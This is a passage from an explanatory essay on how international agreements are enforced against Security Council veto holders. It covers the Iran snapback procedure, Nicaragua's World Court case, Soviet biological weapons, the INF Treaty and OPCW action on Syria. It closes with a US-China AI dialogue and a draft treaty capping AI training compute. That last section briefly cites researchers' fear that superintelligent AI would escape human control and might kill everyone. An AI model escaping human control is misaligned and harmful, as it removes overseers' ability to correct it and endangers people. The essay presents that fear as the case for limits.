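Iran's case began in the same way. The IAEA board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, and by June 2010 the Council had adopted six resolutions, four of which imposed sanctions. All five permanent members voted for all six. In July 2015 the five, together with Germany and the European Union, agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with Iran. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work and closer inspection in exchange for an end to the sanctions.

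The exchange was risky for the Western governments. If Iran cheated after the sanctions had gone, they would need a new resolution to bring them back, and Russia or China could veto it. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015, dealt with this by reversing the question on which the Council would vote. Paragraphs 11 and 12 set out the procedure:

1. A state taking part in the agreement notifies the Council of an issue that it believes to be "significant non-performance" of commitments.
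2. Any member of the Council may then submit a draft resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted. If nobody has done so within ten days, the Council's president must submit one.
3. The Council votes on the draft within thirty days of the notification.
4. If the Council has not adopted it when the thirty days run out, all the old sanctions apply again.

Suppose fourteen members want to keep the sanctions lifted and France does not. France vetoes the draft resolution that would keep them lifted, and the sanctions return. If instead fourteen members want the sanctions back and Russia does not, Russia can only vote for the draft, which fails with one vote, and the sanctions still return. Both countries have a veto, but it is useful only to a government that wants to punish Iran. To keep the sanctions lifted, Iran's supporters would need nine votes and no veto from the United States, Britain or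 France.

Any participating state could start snapback by notifying the UN Security Council. This included Germany, which has no veto and is often not on the Council. To restore the sanctions, Germany would then have needed a permanent member to veto the draft resolution keeping them lifted, or the draft to get too few votes to pass. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* incorrectly describes snapback as a procedure that a permanent member had to start, by proposing to keep the sanctions lifted and then vetoing its own proposal.

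Snapback was a better device than the one Baruch's delegation designed in 1946, which relied on each permanent member keeping a promise about how it would vote. Snapback didn't rely on such a promise from Russia or China, because they had already cast the necessary votes in 2015 for a binding Council resolution.

Snapback could, however, restore only the penalties that the Council had imposed between 2006 and 2010, and the whole arrangement was to expire on 18 October 2025 if nobody had used it. It would have brought back the same sanctions for a small excess of enriched uranium as for a secret bomb, although the notifying state could decide that a small breach was not "significant". Iran had also declared in the agreement that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments, so a government that used snapback would probably lose the inspections and limits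 it was trying to enforce. This helps explain why the European governments waited six years to use it after Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

Russia did not complain about any of this in 2015. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) records the Russian representative praising the agreement's "reliable filters" for resolving disagreements.

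### The American attempt of 2020

The United States was the first government to try snapback, although it had already left the agreement. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. In August 2020 his administration asked the Council to extend the expiring embargo on arms sales to Iran and got only one vote besides its own. Six days later, on 20 August, it tried to trigger snapback by notifying the Council of Iran's non-performance under Resolution 2231.

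The resolution allowed a "participant State" to do this, and the dispute was over whether the United States still was one. In a legal memorandum that the United Nations (2020) circulated, the Americans argued that the resolution named them as a participant and so gave them a fixed right. They said that leaving the nuclear agreement, a non-binding political arrangement, could not change the text of a binding resolution. This was a reasonable argument about the wording. The counterargument was that a state which has announced the end of its participation is not a participant in any ordinary sense, and that the Council can hardly have meant to let a government abandon a bargain and then enforce it.

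Thirteen of the other fourteen members, including Britain and France, rejected the notification. Under the resolution, the president had to submit a draft if nobody else did, but Indonesia, which held the presidency, said it could take no further action because the members disagreed. No vote took place. The thirty days ran out, and the United States announced on 19 September that the sanctions had returned, but almost nobody acted as if they had. The Secretary-General did not restore the sanctions list, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

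Acheson had told Ross in 1946 that no sanction was automatic. Snapback was about as automatic as lawyers could make it, but it still required the Security Council's president to accept the notification, officials to republish a list, and governments to instruct their customs officers and banks. In 2020 none of them acted, because they did not accept that the procedure had started.

### The notification of August 2025

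In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. On 12 August, Britain, France and Germany, which had clearly remained in the agreement, wrote to the Council that the conditions for snapback existed. On 28 August they notified it that Iran was in significant non-performance. A report by the Secretary-General records both letters (United Nations, 2025). The snapback procedure takes thirty days, and the power to use it would expire seven weeks after the second letter.

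The Europeans used the thirty days to bargain, offering to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, dealt with concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. On 9 September Iran and the agency signed an agreement in Cairo on cooperation at the country's nuclear facilities, including the bombed ones. Russia called this serious progress. France replied that Iran still would not meet the minimal demand of disclosing where 450 kilograms of enriched uranium were. The threat of sanctions seems to have won some concessions, though it is impossible to separate its effect from that of the bombing.

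On 19 September the Council voted on the draft that would have kept the sanctions lifted. The draft failed, with four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions (Guyana and South Korea), according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026. The count was the same, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

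Both drafts were five votes short of the nine they needed, so the Western vetoes made no difference to either result. But Resolution 2231 still brought the sanctions back, because it required a vote to continue relief rather than a vote to impose sanctions. Without it, the governments that wanted sanctions would have had to propose them. The nine that voted against relief might just have been enough to pass a resolution, but Russia or China would then have vetoed it.

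Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) gives the time of the sanctions' return as 8 p.m. on 27 September in New York, which was midnight GMT, so some accounts date it to 28 September. Russia's representative had already told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback."

Russia and China gave three legal reasons. They argued that the Europeans could not invoke the agreement because they had broken it themselves, and they objected to how the Europeans had started the procedure. They also argued that, without a valid snapback, Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule on 18 October 2025 and had permanently removed Iran from the Council's agenda.

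The text favours the Europeans on the first point. The British representative said that a notification by a participant that believes there is significant non-performance "is all that is required", and paragraph 11 does depend on the notifying state's belief, with no condition on that state's own conduct. The procedural objection is stronger. The agreement had its own machinery for disputes, and according to a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), a complaint had to start there before it could reach the Council. The Europeans answered that they had opened that machinery in January 2020. Their critics could fairly reply that a five-year-old complaint was a weak basis for an emergency procedure. The third point depends entirely on the other two, and no court has ruled on any of the three.

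### Sanctions that two permanent members do not recognise

This time the UN's officials accepted the notification. The Secretariat told the Council in a published briefing that the earlier sanctions "were re-applied on 27 September 2025", and it put the sanctions list back online. The European Union restored its own sanctions within two days. Turkey had voted against the last round of Iran sanctions in 2010, as a Council member, but it froze the assets of listed Iranians and Iranian organisations within a week. Turkey's freeze is the best evidence that the waiver had a practical effect. The European Union could have acted without the Council, but Turkey trades heavily with Iran and would probably not have frozen the assets at the request of London or Washington.

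Russia and China acted as if the sanctions on Iran had not been restored. Their refusal matters a great deal because the sanctions, as the American representative described them, are narrowly scoped to Iran's nuclear, missile and conventional arms programmes. They don't ban the purchase of Iranian oil, which the United States already punished under its own laws. The embargo on selling major weapons to Iran has little effect if Russia and China ignore it, since Western governments would not have sold Iran such weapons anyway. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reported an American accusation that Russia supplied attack helicopters in January 2026 in breach of the restored embargo, which Russia does not accept was in force.

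China and Russia also stopped the bodies overseeing the sanctions from working. The old sanctions had a committee of Council members, known as the 1737 Committee after the resolution that created it, and a panel of experts. Both were formally restored. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), a briefing by an independent organisation that follows the Council, the committee had still not met by June 2026. It had received eight names for the expert panel from the UN Secretariat and a proposed update to the sanctions list from the United States, but had approved neither, apparently because China and Russia objected. They also blocked the committee's reports to the Council.

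Russia and China could do this because the committee agrees on its reports by consensus, so any member could object, whether or not it had a veto in the Council. The snapback procedure in Resolution 2231 removed the veto over whether the sanctions would return, but the resolution left the committee's consensus rule in place.

The one kind of business the committee managed was considering requests to exempt money from the asset freeze. It received thirteen and allowed them all. China and Russia wrote each time that they did not recognise the committee or the sanctions. The requests are a small sign that the sanctions were having an effect somewhere, because an exemption is needed only when a bank is holding the money.

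Russia and China voted against holding the Council's meetings on the matter in March and June 2026, but lost both times by eleven votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. They could not veto the meetings because the agenda is procedural. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, Liberia's delegate said in June that the Council "must never allow disagreement to eliminate action" and proposed that the Secretariat itself report on the sanctions until the committee could work.

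On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board reported Iran to the Council for non-compliance, twenty years after it first did so. *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud 2026) describes a failed attempt to get the committee working again when the Council met the next day. The expert panel had an annual mandate, like the one for North Korea, and it was due to expire on 26 September (Anadolu Agency 2026, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). On 17 September the United States asked the Council to renew the mandate. Eleven members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the renewal.

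The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that the British ambassador compared this veto with Russia's 2024 veto over North Korea and insisted that the sanctions "remain fully in force". She was probably right in law. The restored sanctions have no end date, so Russia and China cannot end them with a veto, just as Russia could not end those on North Korea. The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* points out that the committee has no fixed term either. Russia and China could block only the panel, because it alone needed renewing.

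How much this matters depends on what one wanted from snapback. Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that favours pressure on Tehran, told RFE/RL (2025) in September that he would judge its success by whether the Americans and Europeans could recreate a panel of experts. It failed that test, but the test seems a little harsh. A panel only reports on enforcement, the North Korean case shows that governments can do much of that reporting themselves, and Turkey did not need a panel to freeze assets. But without one, a government that quietly stops enforcing the sanctions is less likely to be found out.

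The restored sanctions also soon became a minor part of Iran's troubles. Israel and the United States attacked the country again in February 2026. A ceasefire followed in April, but by June the American navy was blockading Iranian ports. The blockade, which the United States imposed on its own, stops far more trade than any of the six resolutions did. Nobody can separate the economic effect of the UN sanctions from that of the war, or say whether the sanctions would have changed Iran's behaviour given several years of peace.

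### A waiver against somebody else

In North Korea's case, the Council kept the veto but still imposed harsh penalties for eleven years, and China and, for a time, Russia largely enforced them. In Iran's case, the waiver restored sanctions as its drafters intended, but Russia and China, whose vetoes it bypassed, refused to enforce them. Consent given when the penalties were imposed led to more enforcement than consent given ten years in advance. China voted for the August 2017 ban on North Korean coal and, as the main buyer of that coal, had the means to enforce it.

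Snapback still spared the Western governments a negotiation they would have lost, and it gave undecided governments a legal duty to act. A waiver can do this much against a protected state, but it cannot make the protector join in. Russia and China protected Iran by continuing to trade with it, without going to war for it or sending it troops. In 1946 one could have hoped that a protector would be embarrassed to break a binding Council decision openly, but Russia and China avoided most of that embarrassment by denying that any such decision existed.

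The permanent members also accepted the waiver only because it was aimed at another state. All five were parties to the Iran agreement and had made commitments under it, chiefly to lift sanctions and keep them lifted. When the United States broke those commitments in 2018, IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping within its limits. Resolution 2231 set no penalty for this breach. As a participating state, Iran could have notified the Council of American non-performance, but the procedure could only restore sanctions on Iran.

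## Four disputes in which a veto-holding state was the accused or its protector

In four other disputes, governments accused a permanent member of the Security Council, or a state it was protecting, of breaking an agreement. In each dispute, finding a violation was a separate step from punishing it. A court, the members of a treaty or another government can find a violation without going through the Council, and so without facing a veto. Punishment is harder, because binding sanctions and most lawful uses of force need the Council's approval.

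### Nicaragua and the World Court

The International Court of Justice, or World Court, hears disputes between states. A government that accepts the court's compulsory jurisdiction agrees in advance that any other government that has accepted it may sue it there. The United States accepted this jurisdiction in August 1946, the same summer that American delegates were asking the other permanent members to waive the veto over atomic crimes. The United States could end its acceptance on six months' notice, and it excluded disputes under multilateral treaties unless every treaty party affected by the decision was also before the court. Article 94 of the Charter obliges every UN member to comply with the court's decision in any case to which it is a party.

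In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration armed and financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. On 6 April 1984, Washington announced that its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction no longer covered disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. Nicaragua sued three days later. That November, the judges held the United States to the six months' notice required to change its acceptance and decided that they could hear the case. *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the court's overview of the proceedings, records that the United States announced on 18 January 1985 that it would take no further part. The historian Sean Byrnes (2024), in *Letting the World Scream*, notes that it also rejected compulsory jurisdiction altogether before the court ruled on the merits. The United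 States has not accepted compulsory jurisdiction since.

After the Americans left the case, the court's statute still required the judges to satisfy themselves that Nicaragua's claims were well founded in fact and law. The court's press communiqué on the judgment, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), describes how they did this. They heard five Nicaraguan witnesses, whom no American lawyer cross-examined, and disregarded any opinions they gave. They treated press reports with caution and gave particular weight to officials' admissions against their own governments. They also made some use of a State Department publication about Sandinista intervention that nobody had formally submitted. Because of the American condition on multilateral treaties, they could not rule on breaches of the UN Charter. They relied instead on customary law, the rules that bind states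 through general practice, and on a trade and friendship treaty the two countries had signed in 1956.

On 27 June 1986, the court voted twelve to three to reject the American claim of collective self-defence. By the same margin, it found that the United States had broken international law by supporting the contras, attacking Nicaraguan ports and a naval base, and mining Nicaraguan waters. It also found that the president had authorised a government agency to lay the mines and that nobody had publicly warned shipping. The vote on the failure to warn was fourteen to one, and the majority included the American judge, Stephen Schwebel, who dissented on most of the other points. The court ordered the United States to stop and to pay reparations, and said it would set the amount later.

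The court cannot enforce its judgments. Article 94 allows the winning state to go to the Security Council, which may recommend or decide on measures "if it deems necessary". Nicaragua first sought the Council's support in July, without invoking that article, and the United States vetoed the resolution on the 31st. In October, Nicaragua asked for an emergency meeting under Article 94 (Astorga, 1986, *Letter dated 17 October 1986 from the Permanent Representative of Nicaragua*). India's delegate thought this was perhaps the first time a government had used the article to seek compliance with a judgment.

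The UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (1986) then called for "full and immediate compliance" and asked the Secretary-General to keep the Council informed, but it threatened no penalty. The United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1986* lists eleven votes in favour, one against and three abstentions in both July and October. Britain, France and Thailand abstained, while Denmark and Australia, both American allies, voted for compliance. The duty to abstain under Chapter VI did not help Nicaragua in October, because Article 94 is in a different chapter.

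In the UN Security Council's *Provisional verbatim record of the two thousand seven hundred and sixteenth meeting* (1986), Ambassador Vernon Walters defended the United States by arguing that a state comes under the court's jurisdiction only by consent, that the United States had not consented in this case, and that eleven of the other fourteen Council members did not accept compulsory jurisdiction at all. The last point embarrassed some of his critics but did not rebut Nicaragua's case. The United States had accepted compulsory jurisdiction in 1946, and under the court's statute, the court itself settles any dispute about its jurisdiction. Spain, another American ally, made this argument on the day of the October vote, according to the UN Security Council's *Provisional verbatim record of the two thousand seven hundred and eighteenth meeting* (1986).

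Walters also told the Council that American policy towards the contras had "in no way changed". On 18 October, ten days before the second veto, President Reagan had signed a law giving them new aid. On 3 November the General Assembly called for compliance with the judgment by 94 votes to 3, with 47 abstentions, but it could only make recommendations. Congress refused further military aid in February 1988, after a scandal over secret funding for the contras, but the judgment played little visible part in that decision.

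The United States never paid reparation. In 1990 Nicaraguan voters replaced the Sandinistas with a government that wanted American help, and in September 1991 that government dropped the case. According to *Discontinuance by Nicaragua of Case Against the United States* (2017), the government's letter to the court cited agreements with Washington to promote Nicaragua's economic, commercial and technical development. Nicaragua, a small country that had won in court, gave up its claim in return for better relations with the United States, which is roughly what one would expect when nobody could make the United States pay.

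The government of Daniel Ortega, the Sandinista leader who returned to power in 2007, insisted in a letter to the UN that Nicaragua had never waived its compensation, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2023). That is hard to reconcile with the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (1991), an order that records Nicaragua's decision to renounce "all further right of action based on the case". In June 2026, on the judgment's fortieth anniversary, a Nicaraguan station was still reporting that the court had ordered the United States to pay a base sum of 17 billion dollars, although the judgment set no sum (La Nueva Radio YA's *Hoy se cumple 40 años de la Victoria Jurídica de Nicaragua*).

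Other permanent members have treated the court in much the same way. In March 2022 the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine. In April 2026 Russia was still attacking Ukraine in violation of that order, according to Associated Press' *World Court celebrates 80-year anniversary* (2026).

### Soviet biological weapons and the complaint nobody made

Nicaragua at least got a finding before it went to the Council. Even a finding is difficult to get under the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. Under Article VI, a member that finds another in breach may complain to the Security Council with whatever evidence it has, and all members promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. A permanent member can therefore veto the investigation as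 well as the punishment. Britain's first draft, in 1969, would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate reports of a biological attack, but the final text left investigations to the Council.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then enlarged its weapons programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made drugs and vaccines, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least sixty-six people downwind. The United States asked Moscow for an explanation the following March. Soviet officials replied that people had eaten infected meat.

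Washington accused Moscow in public but never lodged a complaint under Article VI. A Soviet veto was certain, which was an obvious reason but probably not the only one. The evidence was incomplete, since no outsider had examined the plant, and several American scientists found the meat story believable. A complaint would also have required Washington to reveal some of its intelligence to Moscow. If the Council had then done nothing, Moscow could have claimed that the accusation was unproven.

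The proof came from people who had worked in the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. His defection gave the British and American governments a senior witness, but they protested to Mikhail Gorbachev in private, while they needed his cooperation on German unification and nuclear arms. Soviet officials let them visit four sites in January 1991. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to end it. That September the three governments agreed to visit one another's facilities, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, before any Western inspector had entered the main Russian military laboratories.

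The Soviet Union therefore faced almost no penalty for what was probably the largest known violation of any arms treaty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares security agreements to find lessons for AI, concludes that the convention relied too heavily on states reporting on themselves and had no means of verification. That conclusion is correct but incomplete. Inspectors might have found Biopreparat years earlier, and an official finding would have been harder to dismiss than an American accusation. But under Article VI, the next step would still have been a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

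Since the late 1980s, the UN Secretary-General has been able to investigate a reported use of chemical or biological weapons at any member's request without a Security Council vote, which partly avoids the veto. This power covers only the use of such weapons, so it would not extend to a secret factory.

In 2022, fifty years after the convention opened for signature, Russia became the first government to use Article VI. It accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The Americans said they were helping the laboratories detect disease outbreaks and store dangerous samples safely. Russia first called a formal consultation of the convention's members in Geneva, which ended in September without agreement. In October it sent its complaint to the Council and proposed that a commission of all fifteen Council members investigate. UN disarmament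 officials told the Council that they knew of no such weapons programme and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate the claims.

The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China voted for the commission, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the ten elected members abstained. The draft needed nine votes and got two, so it would have failed even without the three Western vetoes. Russia could have blocked any investigation of itself with its own vote, but to start one against the United States it needed at least seven votes besides its own and China's, and no veto.

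The vote is little evidence of whether an honest complaint would succeed, because most governments found this accusation unconvincing. A strong case against the United States would presumably have attracted more support and still been vetoed by the United States. Washington has officially assessed since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive biological programme, but has not made an Article VI complaint about it. As of 2026, the convention still has no inspectorate.

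### The missile treaty with no judge

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had only two parties, the United States and the Soviet Union, and Russia later took over the Soviet obligations. It banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites for another ten years. The treaty sent disputes to a Special Verification Commission, which could settle them only if both governments agreed. Wasil and colleagues describe the same rule in the commissions that oversaw the START treaties on longer-range weapons.

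In practice each government judged the other's compliance. In July 2014 the State Department announced its finding that Russia had broken the treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile of forbidden range. To protect its sources, it did not publicly name the missile, and Russian officials said the charge was too vague to answer. The United States named the missile, the 9M729, only in late 2017. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said its maximum range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign military attachés a launcher and an empty missile container, neither of which could establish how far the missile flew.

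Russia also accused the United States of breaches, objecting to the target missiles used in American missile defence tests, to American armed drones, and to the launchers at an American missile defence base in Romania. The charge about the launchers was the most serious. American warships fire cruise missiles from launchers of the same family, and Russia argued that the ones in Romania could do so too. The United States replied that the land-based version lacked the necessary equipment and had never launched a cruise missile. A neutral inspector might have resolved this in a few visits, but the treaty provided for none, and the two countries' inspections of each other had ended in 2001.

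The Security Council veto was irrelevant, because the treaty gave the Council no role in enforcement and the United States did not ask for a resolution against Russia. In December 2018 NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American finding, after Washington had shared more of its intelligence with them. Later that month Russia asked the General Assembly to support preserving the treaty, but lost by 46 votes to 43, with 78 abstentions.

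The United States first applied modest pressure. It began research on a comparable missile and in December 2017 restricted exports to two Russian companies that it linked to the weapon. On 2 February 2019 it suspended its obligations, relying on the ordinary rule that one party to a two-party treaty may suspend it if the other seriously breaches it, and gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its own obligations the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres, using a launcher from the disputed family.

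Withdrawing from the INF Treaty was the strongest remedy the United States had, but it also freed Russia from the treaty's limits. According to the United States, Russia had already secretly deployed a banned missile, and it could now build more openly. The argument for leaving was that only the United States was still observing the ban, and that it also wanted such missiles in Asia, where China was under no restriction. Russia, in turn, lost its legal protection against American missiles of the same class. In 2024 the United States sent a land-based launcher able to fire them to the Philippines. That November Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025 Russia abandoned the moratorium on deployment that it had announced after the treaty ended, and in January 2026 it used the new missile against Ukraine again.

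The dispute over New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, went much the same way. As Wasil and colleagues recount, the State Department reported in January 2023 that Russia was refusing inspections and joint commission meetings. Russia suspended its participation a month later, blaming Western support for Ukraine, and the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas in response. Both governments said they would still respect the numerical limits. The treaty expired in February 2026.

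### Chemical weapons in Syria and Russia's lost seat

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) comes closest to what Evatt wanted in 1946, a treaty body that makes its own decisions and gives no member a veto. It verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, possession and use of chemical weapons and has 193 members. All members meet in a conference, which elects an Executive Council of forty-one. On important matters, both bodies seek consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if they fail to reach it. The conference may suspend a violator's rights in the organisation and can refer especially grave cases to the UN.

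Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened to bomb the country. Russia, the Syrian government's protector, helped arrange the deal for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. The Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2118 and decided to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not comply. Imposing them required another vote, as did carrying out the Council's later promise to cut North Korea's oil.

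Reports of chlorine attacks began within months. OPCW inspectors could establish whether somebody had used a chemical weapon, but their mandate did not let them say who. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia voting in favour, created a joint UN–OPCW inquiry to identify those responsible. The inquiry blamed Syrian government forces for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for attacks with mustard agent. In February 2017 the United States, Britain and France proposed the sanctions that Resolution 2118 had foreshadowed. Nine members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution.

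Russia then blocked the renewal of the inquiry itself, whose mandate was due to expire in November 2017. It vetoed a renewal on 24 October, two days before the inquiry reported that the Syrian government was responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. It vetoed an American proposal to renew the mandate on 16 November and, the next day, a Japanese proposal for a thirty-day extension, which had twelve votes. Russia argued that the investigators had failed to visit Khan Shaykhun and had relied on samples of doubtful origin. The investigators had reason to stay away because the town was in a war zone, but not visiting was a real weakness in their work. However, if Russia had mainly wanted a better investigation, it would have had little reason to veto thirty more days to negotiate how to run one.

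A veto can therefore prevent a finding when the body that would make it depends on the Security Council for its mandate. OPCW members responded on 27 June 2018, at a special conference that Britain had requested, by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The decision needed two-thirds of the members voting for or against, and Russia's vote counted the same as any other member's.

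Russia objected that the convention does not mention assigning blame and that the majority was taking over the Security Council's work. The first point has some merit, because the drafters gave the organisation no explicit power to assign blame. But the convention makes the conference responsible for reviewing compliance, which is difficult to do without asking who did what. The second point is wrong because the new team could name a government but could not sanction or prosecute it, and the Council kept all its existing powers.

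The team published its first report in April 2020 and attributed three attacks in March 2017 to the Syrian air force. When Syria missed the deadline for declaring its remaining weapons, the conference suspended its voting rights and barred it from the Executive Council in April 2021, by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Suspension was a small penalty for a government accused of gassing its own citizens. Governments acting without the UN's authority imposed larger ones. The United States struck a Syrian air base with cruise missiles in April 2017 and, with Britain and France, struck chemical weapons sites a year later. Western governments also imposed their own sanctions. None of this removed President Bashar al-Assad, whom rebels overthrew in December 2024. The new Syrian authorities invited the inspectors back to look for what was left of his chemical programme.

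By then Russia was among the accused. In March 2018 a nerve agent had poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it, and more than twenty countries together expelled about 150 Russian diplomats. OPCW laboratories confirmed the British identification of the chemical but did not name a culprit. In 2024 the United States accused Russian troops of using a choking agent, chloropicrin, in Ukraine. OPCW teams later found a riot-control agent, which the convention bans as a method of warfare, in samples that Ukraine had collected at the front. Their mandate, again, did not include identifying who had used it.

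In November 2023 Russia lost the seat on the OPCW's Executive Council that it had held since the organisation began work in 1997. Its regional group had more candidates than seats, so the conference held a secret ballot, and Russia did not get enough votes. It stood again a year later and lost. The defeats mattered to a government that values its position in international bodies, and no veto could prevent them. But governments did not have to give reasons for their votes, and many were probably reacting to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia kept its membership and its vote in the conference, and it accepted no new duty.

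In February 2026 five European governments announced that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024, had been poisoned with a toxin found in South American frogs. They told the OPCW that they considered Russia in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia denied the accusation.

### Which findings and penalties escape the veto

The veto could not stop a finding when a body outside the Security Council had the power to make it and the accused could not block that body's vote. The World Court had that power because the United States had accepted its jurisdiction decades before the dispute. The OPCW gained it during its dispute, over Russian opposition, because its rules let two-thirds of the voting members extend its work. The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent body. The missile treaty left findings to the two governments, and an accuser's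 finding, even if correct, is weaker evidence than a judge's.

The veto also did not apply to a few penalties. An organisation can take away what it grants, such as a vote or a place on its council, and the OPCW did this to Syria. Evatt's proposal to cut off a violator's atomic fuel relied on the same principle, and would have been a harsher penalty because fuel is worth more than a vote. In all four disputes, sanctions binding every state and UN authorisation of force remained subject to the veto. Even a request that the United States obey a court judgment, with no penalty attached, was vetoed.

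The remaining remedies depended on how strong the injured state was. The United States could answer a Russian missile by leaving the treaty and building its own. Nicaragua could not usefully threaten to mine American harbours, and it had little to offer Washington except dropping the lawsuit. Suspension and withdrawal can therefore put some pressure on a great power when the injured party is another great power, but they also end the limits the treaty was meant to enforce. Withdrawal is even worse when many states share a treaty. If Britain had left the Chemical Weapons Convention over Salisbury, it would have weakened a ban it wanted to keep without harming Russia.

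Acheson had predicted that a great power's breach would split the parties into two roughly equal blocs, but many governments took neither side in these disputes. Forty-seven states abstained on Nicaragua, seventy-eight on the missile treaty, and ten of the fifteen Council members on Russia's biological complaint. These were only votes on resolutions, and governments might take sides quickly if war were close. An independent finding is most useful to the governments that abstained, since they have less reason than the accuser's allies to believe the accusation. In 1986, after the World Court had ruled against the United States, its allies Denmark and Australia voted against it, but no government could compel it to comply.

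## A draft AI treaty and the question of who could punish the United States or China

At the end of November 2026, no treaty limited how powerful an AI system the United States or China could build. The American government was relying on voluntary commitments from companies. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force.

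Four days earlier, the American and Chinese governments had announced a dialogue on AI. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council calls it the AI Dialogue. The two announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), otherwise match closely. The governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, hold their next exchange by November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected them to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

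Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met on 19 November. The meeting produced little publicly. Xi called for closer communication on the safety risks of AI and for keeping it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. No written statement after the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

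The incident channel could still help with enforcement, because one government might mistake the other's accident for a breach. But such a channel carries only the warnings a government chooses to send.

### A treaty text from November 2025

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would escape human control and might kill everyone. They think a long halt is the only acceptable response, but admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

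The treaty would restrict training, the computation that sets a model's internal parameters. It measures training in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody may add more than 10²³ operations of training to a model that existed before the treaty.
- Any run above 10²² operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors may refuse.
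- Any group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The draft treaty deliberately sets a low ceiling on the computation used to train a model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much as the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit computation instead. They would also ban research into training methods that need less computation. They use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by two-thirds each year, and at that rate a fixed ceiling would soon allow dangerous models.

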